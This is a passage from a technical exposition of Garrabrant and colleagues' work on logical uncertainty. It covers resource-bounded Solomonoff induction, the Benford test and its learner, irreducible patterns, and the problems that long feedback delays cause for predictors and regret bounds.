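Demski also pointed out that programs can coordinate their answers without flipping coins, by having the answers written into their code. Different programs contain different answers, so SIA gets its probabilities from the programs' relative weights, although each program answers with certainty. Each extra bit of length lowers a program's weight under SIA by three bits. Demski thought storing answers would still be worthwhile in a sequence of mathematical statements, where one remembered fact helps with many later questions. In the XOR sequence, an answer at position 2k+1 helps with only one later bit. Storing that answer saves a copying program about 1 bit and loses it about 3, so flipping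 a coin is better.

### What remained unproved

Neither Garrabrant nor Demski wrote a formal proof that SIA fails. In the discussion below *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant said he had no proof for the original sequence of all mathematical statements. He claimed failure only for the restricted sequence, and argued that nothing in SIA's code depends on which sequence it receives, so there was no reason to expect it to do better on the full one. Demski thought the argument for the restricted sequence could be turned into a proof.

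The July post makes a more specific claim about the limiting probabilities, again without a full proof. The comparison of losses shows that a program which always gives 1/3 at powers of 10 does worse than one that copies. A proof that SIA's predictions approach exactly 4/9 and 5/9 would also have to rule out every other kind of program that might take the lead, including an endless succession of different ones. The random choice among programs that Garrabrant used in the easy case would be a natural tool for this.

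Garrabrant believed that the failure would generalize to an impossibility result for any learner that goes through programs, scores them by how many answers they get right, and samples them by simplicity and score. Such a theorem would have to depend on late feedback, because subsequence induction also weights programs by their past success and converges when feedback is immediate. It would not cover the algorithm in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which looks for simple classes of similar statements and provably finds the right probability for the first digits of enormous numbers if those digits are pseudorandom.

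### Answering the old questions again

A copied answer is harmful because the program made the original guess with too little time. One remedy is to redo all the guesses with the time available now. In August 2015 the *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* series added an iterated version of resource-bounded Solomonoff induction, which came out of conversations with the researcher Benja Fallenstein. To predict bit n, it generates its own sequence of n bits and returns the last one.

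1. It runs E for n steps and keeps the bits that E prints.
2. For each position i from 1 to n, it draws random programs until one passes a test. The program must output every known bit correctly when it receives the true bits before it as input. For the j-th bit it has 2^(n+j−i) steps.
3. It gives the successful program the i − 1 bits invented so far, runs it for 2^n steps, and adds its output to them.

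Every invented bit comes from a program with the same 2^n steps, so no answer has to be consistent with one produced in less time.

The XOR sequence shows how this is meant to help. Since the learner now has 2^n steps, f must be slower to compute, say 4^n steps. When n = 10^k, the learner has enough time at position 2k+1 to compute f(2k+1). A good program would make the bit there a 1 with probability 1/3 if f(2k+1) is 0, and 2/3 if it is 1. At position 10^k, the learner copies that bit if f(2k+1) is 0 and reverses it if f(2k+1) is 1, so the result is a 1 with probability 1/3 in both cases.

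But the test in step 2 gives the learner no reason to choose such a program. At position 2k+1 the test allows at least 2^(n−2k) steps for each known bit, whereas E printed all the known bits in n steps, so a program can pass by running a copy of E. The test doesn't depend on what the program would output if E took too long, as E does on bit 2k+1. A program that falls back on a fair coin, or on 0, therefore passes as easily as one that falls back on the right probabilities. With a fair coin at position 2k+1, the copied answer at 10^k would be 1 with probability 1/2.

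The proposal was presented with no positive results, only a suspicion that it would get simple cases right. It also included two possible changes: giving simple programs still more weight, or letting programs run longer but with less weight. Neither change would make the test at early positions harder.

### A sparse and unpredictable training set

*Fixing resource bounded Solomonoff induction draft* also attributes SIA's failure to programs that "double down on past mistakes". Its fix leaves the old guesses unchanged but stops rewarding programs for agreeing with them. The learner checks programs only at a small set of *training positions*, spaced so far apart that a program that reaches one has time to compute the correct bits at all earlier training positions.

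Let A(n) be a fast-growing function such that E always computes bit n within A(n) steps. Any two training positions i < j must satisfy A(i) < j. In the XOR sequence, E(2k+1) takes about 2^(10^k) steps, so A(2k+1) is far larger than 10^k. Therefore 2k+1 and 10^k can never both be training positions, and copying never improves a program's record. When 10^k is a training position, copying worsens the record by 0.07 bits, the difference between predicting 4/9 or 5/9 and predicting the right answer.

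In the draft, the training positions are partly random as well as spaced out, to keep programs from recognising positions outside the training set. If programs could recognise them, some would do well in training and give arbitrary answers everywhere else, and SIA's successor would draw such programs a fixed share of the time.

The construction divides the positions into long stretches. For each stretch, it picks a random *detector*, a fast program that accepts some positions and not others, choosing the j-th detector on its list with probability 2^(−j). It then goes through the positions until the detector accepts one, and flips a coin to decide whether to add that position, i, to the training set. If i is added, the search continues past A(i). Otherwise, it moves to the next stretch.

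If the j-th detector accepts infinitely many positions, then infinitely many stretches contain an accepted position. The draft's proof shows that the first accepted position in each of these stretches joins the training set with probability at least 2^(−j−2), and that with probability 1 infinitely many of these positions join. So no fast program can pick out an infinite set of positions that are all outside the training set. Detectors can look up the random bits behind much earlier choices, but not the bits that decide whether the current position joins, so they can't use the randomness to avoid positions in the training set.

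To predict bit n, the learner computes the correct bits at all training positions i for which A(i) is safely below n. It then draws random programs until one is right at all of these positions, and outputs that program's answer at n.

The draft claims that this learner converges to the right probability p on any easily recognised set of positions whose bits are pseudorandom with bias p. The proof is by contradiction. If the learner's probability exceeds p by some fixed amount infinitely often, a detector can find those positions by running the learner. Infinitely many of them must then be training positions, where the programs that the learner draws have predicted worse than a coin of bias p. The proof then replaces the programs' answers on the pseudorandom set with flips of a coin whose bias is closer to p, as in the argument for SIA, and concludes that the changed programs should have displaced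 the originals.

The draft itself marks the mistake, in capitals, in the middle of the proof. The proof assumes that a random program's probability of being right at the other training positions stays the same given that it was right on the pseudorandom ones. That probability can change even if no program copies its old guesses. For example, a program might begin by picking another program at random and then follow it everywhere. If it was right on the pseudorandom positions, it is more likely to have picked a good program, and so more likely to be right at the others. Replacing its answers on the pseudorandom set with coin flips removes that connection.

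The mistake leaves the claim unproved but does not show that the learner fails. The author hoped to repair the proof. A later method for late feedback also compares predictors on sparse sets of positions. Even if the claim is true, the learner needs far more data than SIA. If the first training position in the XOR sequence were 3, the second would have to exceed 1,000, and the third would be a number with more than 10^500 digits.

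## First digits of enormous numbers

SIA was Garrabrant's attempt to pass what he called the *Benford test*. The test requires a learner to quickly assign a probability to each statement of the form "the first digit of 3↑^n 3 is a 1". For n above 2, the number is far too large to compute, and the best available answer is log10(2), or about 0.301. A learner passes if its probabilities converge to that value as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues later built a learner that passes even when the correct answers arrive extremely late, provided the digits behave like coin flips.

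### The numbers and Benford's law

In arrow notation, one arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3^3 = 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation. This makes 3↑↑↑3 a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), containing about 7.6 trillion 3s. The general rules for n arrows, written ↑^n, are

3↑^1 k = 3^k

3↑^n 1 = 3

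3↑^n k = 3↑^(n−1) (3↑^n (k−1)), for n and k above 1.

The first two numbers in the test, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, begin with 2 and 7 respectively. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third number.

Under Benford's law, which describes many collections of numbers, the digit d comes first with frequency log10(1 + 1/d). This is 30.1 per cent for a 1 and 4.6 per cent for a 9. Berger and Hill (2019), in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law*, explain why the powers of 3 obey it. A number begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log10(2), which is about 0.301. The logarithm of 3^n is n times log10(3). Because log10(3) is irrational, a theorem of Hermann Weyl implies that the fractional parts of these multiples spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 30.1 per cent of them fall below log10(2). Six of the first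 twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1.

Every number in the test is a power of 3, but Weyl's theorem applies to the full sequence of powers, and the test uses a vanishingly small selection of them. Another selection could consist entirely of powers that begin with a 1. General theorems about fast-growing sequences don't establish how the test's first digits are distributed either. Berger and Hill consider sequences made by repeatedly squaring a number and adding 1. Almost every starting number gives a sequence that obeys Benford's law, but there is no known way to determine whether 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, ... does.

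A predictor could do far better than the correct frequency of 0.301 by using the order of the digits. The six powers of 3 that begin with a 1 are 3^9, 3^11, 3^13, 3^15, 3^17 and 3^19, which alternate with powers that don't. *A local Benford Law for a class of arithmetic sequences* (2018) shows that the powers of 2 and the factorials also have first digits with the right frequencies, but that the first digits of neighbouring terms are not independent. For almost all sequences that grow doubly exponentially, runs of first digits of any length behave as if independent, but this result doesn't establish the same for any particular sequence.

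The target of 0.301 therefore depends on the unproved assumptions that 30.1 per cent of the numbers 3↑^n 3 begin with a 1, and that no fast program can pick out a subset of them with a different frequency. In the comments on *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant said that he believed the digits were pseudorandom, and that doubters could substitute any other sequence they thought was. His original test used n↑^n n, which is a power of 10, and so begins with a 1, whenever n is a power of 10. Switching to 3↑^n 3 removed these exceptions.

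### Weak and full versions of the test

A programmer can pass the test by writing 0.301 into the code. Garrabrant wanted a learner that would find this probability without being built for the purpose.

In the full test, the statements about first digits are scattered among all other mathematical statements. A list φ1, φ2, φ3, ... contains every sentence that can be written in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The learner receives a number N and must give a probability that φN is true, without being told which sentences will count towards the test.

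In the weak test, the learner can use the fact that only its answers about first digits matter. It predicts a sequence with the true answers to the first-digit questions and a 0 at every other position. SIA was meant to pass this version, but it fails the full one.

### Irreducible patterns

Garrabrant and colleagues define a kind of pseudorandomness based on frequencies so that they can state the test for sequences other than first digits. This definition limits how far the share of true statements can stray in any subset that a fast program can select, whereas the earlier one limited how much a predictor could gain over a constant prediction.

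Let T(N) be a time limit for programs. It may grow very fast, up to 3↑^k N for some fixed k, but the numbers in the Benford test eventually outgrow it because their number of arrows keeps increasing. An infinite set S of positions is an *irreducible pattern* with probability p if it meets three conditions:

- ZFC proves or disproves φN for every N in S.
- Some program recognises the members of S, accepting N within T(N) steps exactly when N is in S.
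- There is a constant c such that, for every program W and every m ≥ 3, the following inequality holds whenever W accepts at least m members of S within the time limit:

|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

Here r is the share of provable statements among the first m members of S that W accepts, and K(W) is the length of W in bits.

The square roots come from the *law of the iterated logarithm*, a theorem about how far the frequency of heads strays from its expected value. After m flips of a coin with bias p, the typical deviation is √(p(1−p)/m). Over an infinite run of flips, however, the frequency exceeds any fixed multiple of this infinitely often. The law gives the exact size of the largest deviations that keep recurring, which is

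√(2p(1−p) · log log m / m).

For p = 0.301 and a million flips, the typical deviation is 0.00046 and the law's limit is 0.00105, about 2.3 times as large. After a trillion flips, the ratio is still only 2.6. A definition whose limit shrank faster would exclude real coin flips, so Garrabrant and colleagues could not have made theirs stricter in this respect.

The factor K(W) is needed because some programs select unusual subsets by luck. A program might contain a list of 100 statements that happen to be true, so the share of true statements in its subset would be 1. But with p = 0.301, the chance that 100 statements chosen beforehand are all true is about 2^(−173), so a program typically needs around 173 bits to find such a subset. The inequality permits larger deviations for longer programs. In a 2015 preprint, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it permits large enough deviations that,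 if independent coin flips decided which statements in S were provable, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

A learner passes the *generalized Benford test* if its probabilities converge to p on every irreducible pattern with probability p. If the statements about 3↑^n 3 form an irreducible pattern with probability log10(2), such a learner also passes the original test.

### How the learner chooses a probability

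The *Benford learner* predicts a statement by looking for a class of similar statements that are true with a stable frequency. It represents each class by a program that accepts the members of that class. These programs only select statements, so the learner doesn't weight them by their past predictions as a mixture would. To answer question N, the learner does the following.

1. It lists the possible probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. It also lists the programs of fewer than log2(N) bits that accept N within T(N) steps.
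2. It considers these programs in pairs, X and Y. X proposes a subset of questions to which N belongs, and Y tests that proposal by selecting part of the subset.
3. For each pair, it goes through the questions up to N that both programs accept, in order. It spends up to T(N) steps looking for a proof or disproof of each, and stops at the first question it can't settle. Let Q be the number of questions settled and F the share that it proved.
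4. It scores each proposed subset X and probability P against each test Y by the larger of K(X) and |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)).
5. For each P and Y, it takes the lowest score that any X achieves. The highest of these over all tests Y is the overall score of P.
6. It outputs the P with the lowest overall score, or the smallest such P if there is a tie.

A low score therefore requires a short program X and a frequency close to P in the parts of the subset that short tests can find. The second quantity in step 4 measures the gap between F and P in the units of the law of the iterated logarithm. Dividing by K(Y) makes the learner less sensitive to long tests, which are more likely to find an unusual part by chance.

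The stopping rule in step 3 prevents a bias that Garrabrant describes in *Benford Test with Gaps*, which arises when the time it takes to settle a statement is related to its truth. Suppose 301 of the first 1,000 statements in a class are true, and the learner has time to prove all 301 but to disprove only 100 of the 699 false ones. Ignoring the unsettled statements would give a frequency of 301/401, or 0.75. If the learner instead stops at the first unsettled statement, it counts every statement before that point, whether true or false.

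### An example with invented counts

Suppose the learner has to judge whether some enormous number begins with a 1. It has already settled 100 million such questions about other numbers, and 30,100,000 of the answers were yes. It has also settled 100 million questions about whether a number begins with a 9, and 4,580,000 of those answers were yes.

A 30-bit program accepts both kinds of question, and the share of yes answers among them is 0.1734. A 40-bit program accepts only questions about a 1, and the share there is 0.301. For simplicity, the learner has only two tests: a 5-bit program that accepts every question and a 10-bit program that accepts only questions about a 1. The table gives the scores, using natural logarithms.

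| Probability | Test | Score with narrow subset | Score with broad subset | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.301 | Every question | 40 | 210 | 40 |
| 0.301 | Questions about a 1 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1734 | Every question | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1734 | Questions about a 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The narrow subset with probability 0.301 passes both tests, so its score is the length of its program, 40. The broad subset with probability 0.1734 does better on the first test because its program is shorter. It fails the second test because the answer was yes for 0.301 of the questions about a 1. The gap of 0.1276 gives it a score of 0.1276 × 10,000 / (10 × 1.707), or 75. The learner therefore selects 0.301, which has the lower score.

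However, every probability between about 0.267 and 0.335 also has an overall score of 40, because the frequency term stays below the length of the program. The learner outputs the smallest of them, 0.267, rather than 0.301. With 10 billion settled questions of each kind, the range would be narrower and the output would be 0.297. With a hundred thousand of each, the program lengths would determine all the scores, and the learner would output 0.

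### Why it converges

The proof has to show that the right probability keeps a low score forever while every other probability eventually gets a high one. Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises S. The proof uses Z both as a proposed subset and as a test.

When the learner takes Z as the proposed subset X, every test Y selects part of S. By the definition of an irreducible pattern, the share of true statements in that part differs from p by less than c · K(Y) · √(log log Q)/√Q. Dividing this difference by the units in step 4 gives less than c. Rounding p down to the nearest available fraction adds a small amount, which the proof bounds by the length of Z. The score of the rounded p therefore stays below the constant C = K(Z) + c, however large N becomes.

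Z can be used to test a probability P that is wrong by at least some fixed amount ε. The overall score of P stays below C only if some program X scores below C against Z, which requires X to be shorter than C bits. Only finitely many programs are that short. If one of them accepts only finitely many members of S, the learner can eventually ignore it. Each of the others selects an infinite part of S, where the frequency approaches p. The distance between that frequency and P stays near or above ε, while √Q/√(log log Q) grows without limit, so the score of X eventually exceeds C.

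Then, for large enough N in S, only probabilities within ε of p can have the lowest overall score. This holds for any ε > 0, so the learner's output converges to p.

The proof allows feedback to arrive late. It requires only that every statement in S has a proof or disproof, so that the number of settled questions eventually grows. On the XOR sequence, where SIA fails, the same method gives the correct probability of 1/3 at powers of 10 if the bits there form an irreducible pattern. According to *Bounded Solomonoff Induction: Three Difficulty Settings*, Garrabrant and his colleagues were aiming for the middle setting, where every bit eventually arrives, but the algorithm extended easily to the hardest setting, where some bits never arrive.

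### Running time and the wait for data

The learner considers about N probabilities, N possible programs X, N possible programs Y and N earlier questions. Its running time is of order T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N), where the logarithm accounts for the overhead of simulating other programs. It can't consider the 40-bit program in the example until N exceeds 2^40, or about a trillion. By then N⁴ is about 10^48. Garrabrant and colleagues meant the algorithm to show that a learner could have this property, not to be practical.

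The theorem gives no useful rate of convergence. It guarantees that the output is close to p once N is large enough, but the required N depends on the unknown constant c and on how long the statements take to settle. In the Benford test, if T(N) is 2^N and nobody finds a shortcut to the first digit of 3↑↑↑3, the learner can't settle the third question until N is a tower of nearly 7.6 trillion 3s. Until then, its only settled answers are that 27 and 7,625,597,484,987 don't begin with a 1. If it had no other relevant classes to learn from, it would output 0 for all the questions in between.

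### Statements outside a fixed pattern

The guarantee also covers only classes of statements with a single fixed probability. Suppose the n-th statement in a class behaves like a coin whose probability of "true" is the fractional part of n√2. A fast program can compute that probability exactly, but the probability is different for every n, so the class as a whole is not an irreducible pattern and the Benford learner has no guarantee on it. With immediate feedback, subsequence induction could learn from the program because its guarantee covers predictors whose probabilities vary.

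A single provable statement fits the definition indirectly, because repeatedly placing "not not" in front of it produces an infinite class of equivalent true statements, which is an irreducible pattern with probability 1. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: Passing the Benford Test* concludes that the learner's probabilities converge to 1 along this class, and to 0 if the original statement is disprovable. If ZFC can neither prove nor disprove the statement, nobody knows whether they converge. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any learner could pass the generalized test and also converge on every statement, to probabilities that satisfy the usual rules, such as that the probability of A equals the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B".

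Every method Garrabrant knew for passing the test stopped at the first apparently undecidable statement in a class, and he thought that stopping there interfered with making the probabilities consistent with one another. In *Benford Test with Gaps*, he tried to extend the test to classes containing undecidable statements. Suppose a third of the statements in a class are true, a third are false and a third are undecidable, with no pattern that a fast program can detect. A natural target probability is 1/2, the share of true statements among the decidable ones.

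Garrabrant shows that no learner can always reach this target. He alters the undecidable statements so that the n-th statement also becomes true if the learner gives probabilities below 3/5 at least n times. If the learner does so only finitely often, only finitely many statements change and the target remains 1/2, which the learner fails to approach. If it does so infinitely often, all the undecidable statements become true and the target rises to at least 2/3, but the learner keeps giving probabilities below 3/5. Garrabrant also knew of no algorithm that met the weaker requirement that the learner's probabilities approach the range from 1/3 to 2/3.

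The definition of an irreducible pattern also excludes long runs of statements that share one unknown answer, as in the entangled Benford test. In such a run, a single coin flip shifts the frequency of true statements across the whole run.

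## One hidden coin predicted many times before it is revealed

After the XOR sequence, Garrabrant described a second sequence on which, he claimed, every learner that he and his colleagues had considered goes wrong, and he had no algorithm that avoided the failure. The sequence is made of ever longer runs, each repeating a single pseudorandom bit, and the learner has to predict the whole run before it can compute that bit. The right prediction is always 1/2. But after guessing one of these bits correctly, a predictor that bets on a few of the runs can appear trillions of bits better than one that always predicts 1/2.

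### The sequence and the gambler

As in the XOR sequence, let f(k) be a pseudorandom bit that takes 2^k steps to compute, but this time with bias 1/2. The new sequence is

E(n) = f(k), where k is the greatest square number that is at most n.

The square numbers divide the sequence into blocks. Positions 9 to 15 all hold f(9), positions 16 to 24 all hold f(16), and in general the block that starts at j² has 2j + 1 positions.

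A learner with n² steps at position n makes 21 predictions about f(100), at positions 100 to 120, but can't compute f(100) until position 2^50. At position 1,000,000, it is about to make 2,001 predictions about f(1,000,000). By then it can compute f(1), f(4) and so on up to f(36), which cover the first 48 positions. It still can't compute another 993 bits that it has already made predictions about.

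No fast program can predict f(k), so the right probability is 1/2 at every position in the block. The bits in a block are all equal, but the learner can't use this because it sees none of them until long after the block has ended. With immediate feedback, only the first bit of each block would be hard to predict, and a program that repeated the previous bit would get the others right.

Garrabrant's gambler, G, is a fast predictor. It finds k, the start of the current block, and outputs 2/3 if k has the form (3↑^m 3)², the square of a number from the Benford test. Otherwise it outputs 1/2, so its loss differs from that of the constant 1/2 predictor only on blocks where it outputs 2/3. If the bit in such a block is 1, G gains log2(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, over the constant predictor at every position. If the bit is 0, G loses about 0.585 bits at every position. In the table, t stands for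 3↑↑↑3.

| m | Start of block | Predictions in block | G's gain if the bit is 1 | G's loss if the bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27² = 729 | 55 | 22.8 bits | 32.2 bits |
| 2 | 7,625,597,484,987², or 5.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 6.3 × 10^12 bits | 8.9 × 10^12 bits |
| 3 | t² | 2t + 1 | about 0.83t bits | about 1.17t bits |

The second bet outweighs the first, and the third outweighs the second by far more, so G's total gain is always close to the result of its latest bet. On average G loses 0.085 bits per prediction on these blocks, so it predicts worse than the constant 1/2. But the bits it bets on must be 1 infinitely often, since otherwise a fast program could profit by betting on 0. Each time the bit is 1, G wins and its total gain reaches a new high.

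On independent fair coin flips with immediate feedback, the chance that a given predictor ever gets 22.8 bits ahead of the constant 1/2 predictor is at most 1 in 7.4 million. Here G has an even chance of gaining that much from its first bet, because log loss counts a win on that one bet as 55 separate gains.

### How the gambler keeps 1/2 from winning

A mixture of G and the constant 1/2 predictor that has n² steps at position n can't compute f(729) until about position 10^110. G's second block starts near position 10^26, so the mixture has to predict that block without the result of the first bet. Each later result is available before the next block starts. The result of the second bet, for example, is available at around position 10^(9 × 10^24), long before the third block.

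If G wins the second bet, its weight relative to the constant predictor's grows by a factor of about 2^(6.3 trillion), so the mixture outputs almost exactly 2/3 at every position in the third block. If G loses, the mixture outputs 1/2 there. Every later win likewise makes the mixture copy G on the next block where G bets. Because G wins infinitely often, the mixture does not converge to 1/2.

Adding a second gambler that outputs 1/3 on the same blocks makes the problem worse. One of the two wins each time, so from the third block on, the mixture outputs about 2/3 or about 1/3 on every block where they bet.

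Garrabrant included SIA among the learners that fail. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* defines SIA so that it keeps a program only if the program reproduces every checked bit. A program that flips a coin of bias 2/3 at each of the 55 positions from 729 on is 7.4 million times as likely to reproduce a run of 1s as a program that flips fair coins. A win therefore favours G over independent fair flips in SIA, as it does in a mixture.

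But SIA's programs can reuse their earlier answers, so a program can flip one fair coin at the start of each block and repeat the result until the block ends. This program gets all 55 bits right with probability 1/2, whatever f(729) is, while G does so with probability at most (2/3)^55, about 1 in 4.8 billion. A repeating program that favours 1 on G's blocks flips only once per block, so it can gain from that bias only once per block. Since the program that repeats fair flips also gives each bit probability 1/2, SIA may well predict this sequence correctly. G's advantage over independent fair flips does not prove that SIA fails here. The XOR sequence, where copying an old answer does harm, is stronger evidence against SIA.

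The guarantee that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for the Benford learner covers only irreducible patterns, whose frequencies stay about as close to p as those of independent flips. The repeated bits in E violate this condition even without a gambler. Among a million independent fair flips, the share of 1s typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.0005. The first million positions of E contain only about 1,000 independent bits, and later bits are repeated more often, so the typical deviation is about 0.018, or 36 times as large. This ratio grows with the length of the sequence.

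A program that selects only G's blocks gives a more extreme result. If G wins its second bet, almost all of the 15 trillion settled questions in this selection are 1s. Tested against a 50-bit program that selects G's blocks, the proposal that all positions have probability 1/2 scores about 21,000, where lower is better. The proof of convergence requires the right probability's score to stay below a fixed constant, so it no longer applies. Garrabrant did not give a full proof that the learner fails, which would also have to rule out other subsets that might still favor 1/2.

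He stressed that his example showed a concrete failure of the existing methods, not an impossibility result. He suspected that a better method could use the fact that no other predictor's lead over the constant 1/2 predictor tends to infinity. G's lead passes every fixed size, but it always collapses later. He and his colleagues already had an algorithm that could find a predictor over which no other predictor gains an unlimited lead, but on many sequences no such predictor exists.

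### The entangled Benford test

The same problem arises with the first digits of enormous numbers. A learner passes the *entangled Benford test* if the probability it gives at time 2^n to the statement "the first digit of 3↑^⌊√n⌋ 3 is a 1" converges to log10(2) as n grows. The number of arrows is ⌊√n⌋, the square root of n rounded down, so questions 9 to 15 all concern the number with three arrows, and questions 16 to 24 all concern the number with four.

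The ordinary Benford test asks about each number once, so a gambler makes one small bet on each. In the entangled version, the number with 1,000 arrows comes up in 2,001 questions. A gambler that outputs 1/2 instead of 0.301 on all of them gains 1,465 bits if the number begins with a 1 and loses 967 bits if it doesn't. Garrabrant left open whether any algorithm could pass.

### Coins repeated ten times as often

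*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) replaces the pseudorandom bits with real coin flips, which avoids having to define the right probability for a bit that a computation has already fixed.

In their environment, the first fair coin fills position 1, the second fills the next 10 positions, the third fills the next 100, and the k-th fills 10^(k−1). A predictor has to make all its predictions about a coin before it sees the result. The score is squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted probability of a 1 and the actual bit. There are two gamblers, one that always outputs 1 and one that always outputs 0. (Under log loss, either would have an infinite loss after a single mistake.)

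The constant 1/2 predictor is *Bayes-optimal* here, meaning that it always makes the prediction with the least expected loss given the outcomes revealed so far. It loses exactly 1/4 per prediction, while each gambler loses 1/2 per prediction on average. But the latest block always contains more than nine tenths of all positions so far, so whichever gambler guessed the latest coin correctly has lost less than 1/10 per prediction. The table shows the totals when the coins come up 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

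| Coin | Result | Predictions so far | Loss of constant 1/2 | Loss of always 1 | Loss of always 0 | Regret of constant 1/2, per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0 | 11 | 2.75 | 10 | 1 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 1 | 111 | 27.75 | 10 | 101 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0 | 1,111 | 277.75 | 1,010 | 101 | 0.159 |
| 5 | 1 | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 1,010 | 10,101 | 0.159 |

In this example, the predictor with the lowest loss changes with every coin, and it is never the constant 1/2 predictor. The constant predictor's regret at the end of a block is always more than 0.15 per prediction, or 15 per cent of the largest possible loss.

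A learner that follows the current leader does even worse. The leader at the end of a block is always the gambler that matched the latest coin, so the learner predicts that coin's result throughout the next block. The next coin matches that result half the time, so the learner's expected loss is 1/2 per prediction, twice that of the constant 1/2 predictor.

Garrabrant and his co-authors expected similar problems with deterministic computations. A learner might have to predict the results of physics simulations that contain many copies of the same chaotic subsystem, with more copies in larger simulations. A predictor that makes extreme guesses about this subsystem would then be right or wrong many times at once.

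### Why no learner's average regret goes to zero

Every learner in this environment has high regret, even one with unlimited computing power, so the constant 1/2 predictor is not unusual. Let N be the number of predictions made by the end of a block, and let B be the number made in that block. Then B is more than 0.9N.

Suppose the learner outputs p for a fair coin whose result it hasn't seen. Its expected loss is

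½(1 − p)² + ½p² = ¼ + (p − ½)²,

which is at least 1/4. Over N predictions its expected total loss is therefore at least 0.25N. Meanwhile, the gambler that guessed the latest coin correctly can be wrong only in earlier blocks, so it loses at most N − B, which is less than 0.1N. The learner's expected regret is therefore more than

0.25N − 0.1N = 0.15N.

This holds at the end of every block, so expected regret per prediction can't go to zero. On average only half of the earlier positions disagree with the latest coin, so the better gambler's expected loss is below 0.05N, and we can raise the bound to 0.2N.

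Garrabrant and colleagues argue from individual runs of the environment instead of from expected losses. If the learner's average probability over a block is at most 1/2 and the coin comes up 1, the learner has high regret against the gambler that always outputs 1. If its average is at least 1/2 and the coin comes up 0, it has high regret against the other gambler. Because the coins are fair, with probability 1 at least one of these cases occurs infinitely often.

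They give 15 per cent as the minimum regret in this argument too, but the calculation gives only 12.5 per cent for a general learner. A lucky learner might have lost nothing before the latest block. If it then favours the wrong outcome, it loses at least B/4, or 0.225N, while the winning gambler may have lost nearly 0.1N. The difference is 0.125N, which still grows in proportion to N, so the conclusion stands.

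The result also holds for log loss if the gamblers output 2/3 and 1/3. No learner's expected loss can then be below 1 bit per prediction, while the gambler that guessed the latest coin correctly loses at most about 0.635 bits per prediction on average. Every learner's expected regret is therefore at least 0.36 bits per prediction at the end of each block.

Average regret behaves differently on Garrabrant's original sequence because the blocks grow more slowly. The block that starts at j² contains only about 2/j of the positions up to its end. If G wins its second bet, it is 6.3 trillion bits ahead of the constant 1/2 predictor, but only about 10^(−13) bits ahead per prediction. A learner could have almost no average regret against G and still copy its wrong probabilities on infinitely many blocks, so low average regret doesn't guarantee convergence on this sequence. In the environment with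 faster-growing blocks, even the predictor that is always right can't keep its average regret low.

### Giving later predictions less weight

Since the gamblers benefit from the length of the latest block, an obvious remedy is to give later predictions less weight. Garrabrant and colleagues consider multiplying the loss at position n by 1/(10n). The weights in each block then add up to about ln(10)/10, or 0.23, however long the block is, so every coin counts about equally. Each gambler falls behind the constant 1/2 predictor by about 0.058 per coin on average, and after enough coins the constant 1/2 predictor has the lower total weighted loss.

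This works only because the weights are matched to the lengths of the blocks. In a second environment, the k-th coin fills 10^(10^k) positions. With weights of 1/(10n), the total weight of the k-th block is about 0.21 × 10^k, ten times that of the block before. The latest coin again accounts for about nine tenths of the total, and the gamblers again take turns in the lead. Weights that fall slightly faster, in proportion to 1/(n ln n), would make these coins count equally too, but an environment with still longer blocks would cause the same problem for those weights.

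No fixed choice of weights avoids this problem. If the weights of all positions sum to infinity, an environment can make each block long enough to carry nine times the weight of everything before it. If the sum is finite, the gamblers' swings are limited, but so is everything else the learner can learn. Even a predictor that gets every bit right then gains only a limited advantage over the constant 1/2 predictor, and that advantage may never make up for a low starting weight. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that someone could choose suitable weights for each particular environment, but consider this little better than writing the right predictor into the learner's code.

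### What standard guarantees say about long delays

Researchers in online learning have studied delayed feedback for more than twenty years, and they have algorithms with proven limits on regret. The simplest method, from a 2002 paper by Weinberger and Ordentlich, is for answers that always arrive d predictions late. The learner runs d + 1 independent copies of an ordinary algorithm and lets them take turns. Each copy then sees the answer to its last prediction before it makes another. If the ordinary algorithm has regret of at most r(n) after n predictions with immediate feedback, the copies together have regret of at most

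(d + 1) · r(n/(d + 1)).

Suppose r(n) is √n, and the learner makes a million predictions with a delay of 99. Each of the 100 copies makes 10,000 predictions and has regret of at most 100, so the total regret is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per prediction. With immediate feedback, it would be at most 0.001 per prediction.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) extends this method to varying delays. The number of copies depends on the largest number of predictions that are pending at once, meaning their outcomes have not yet been revealed. If the delays are independent and have the same distribution, the expected number of pending predictions never exceeds the average delay. But on Garrabrant's sequence, nearly all past predictions are pending. After n predictions the learner would need almost n copies, and most of them would make one prediction and never learn anything.

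Newer algorithms don't use copies, and their guarantees depend on the *total delay*, D. To compute D, count how many further predictions the learner makes before each prediction's answer arrives, or before the sequence stops at position n, and add up these counts. For the broad class of convex losses, the guaranteed regret is of order √(n + D). *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) achieves this with an algorithm that doesn't need to know the delays in advance. It also proves that D equals the sum, over all predictions, of the number of earlier predictions still waiting for answers.

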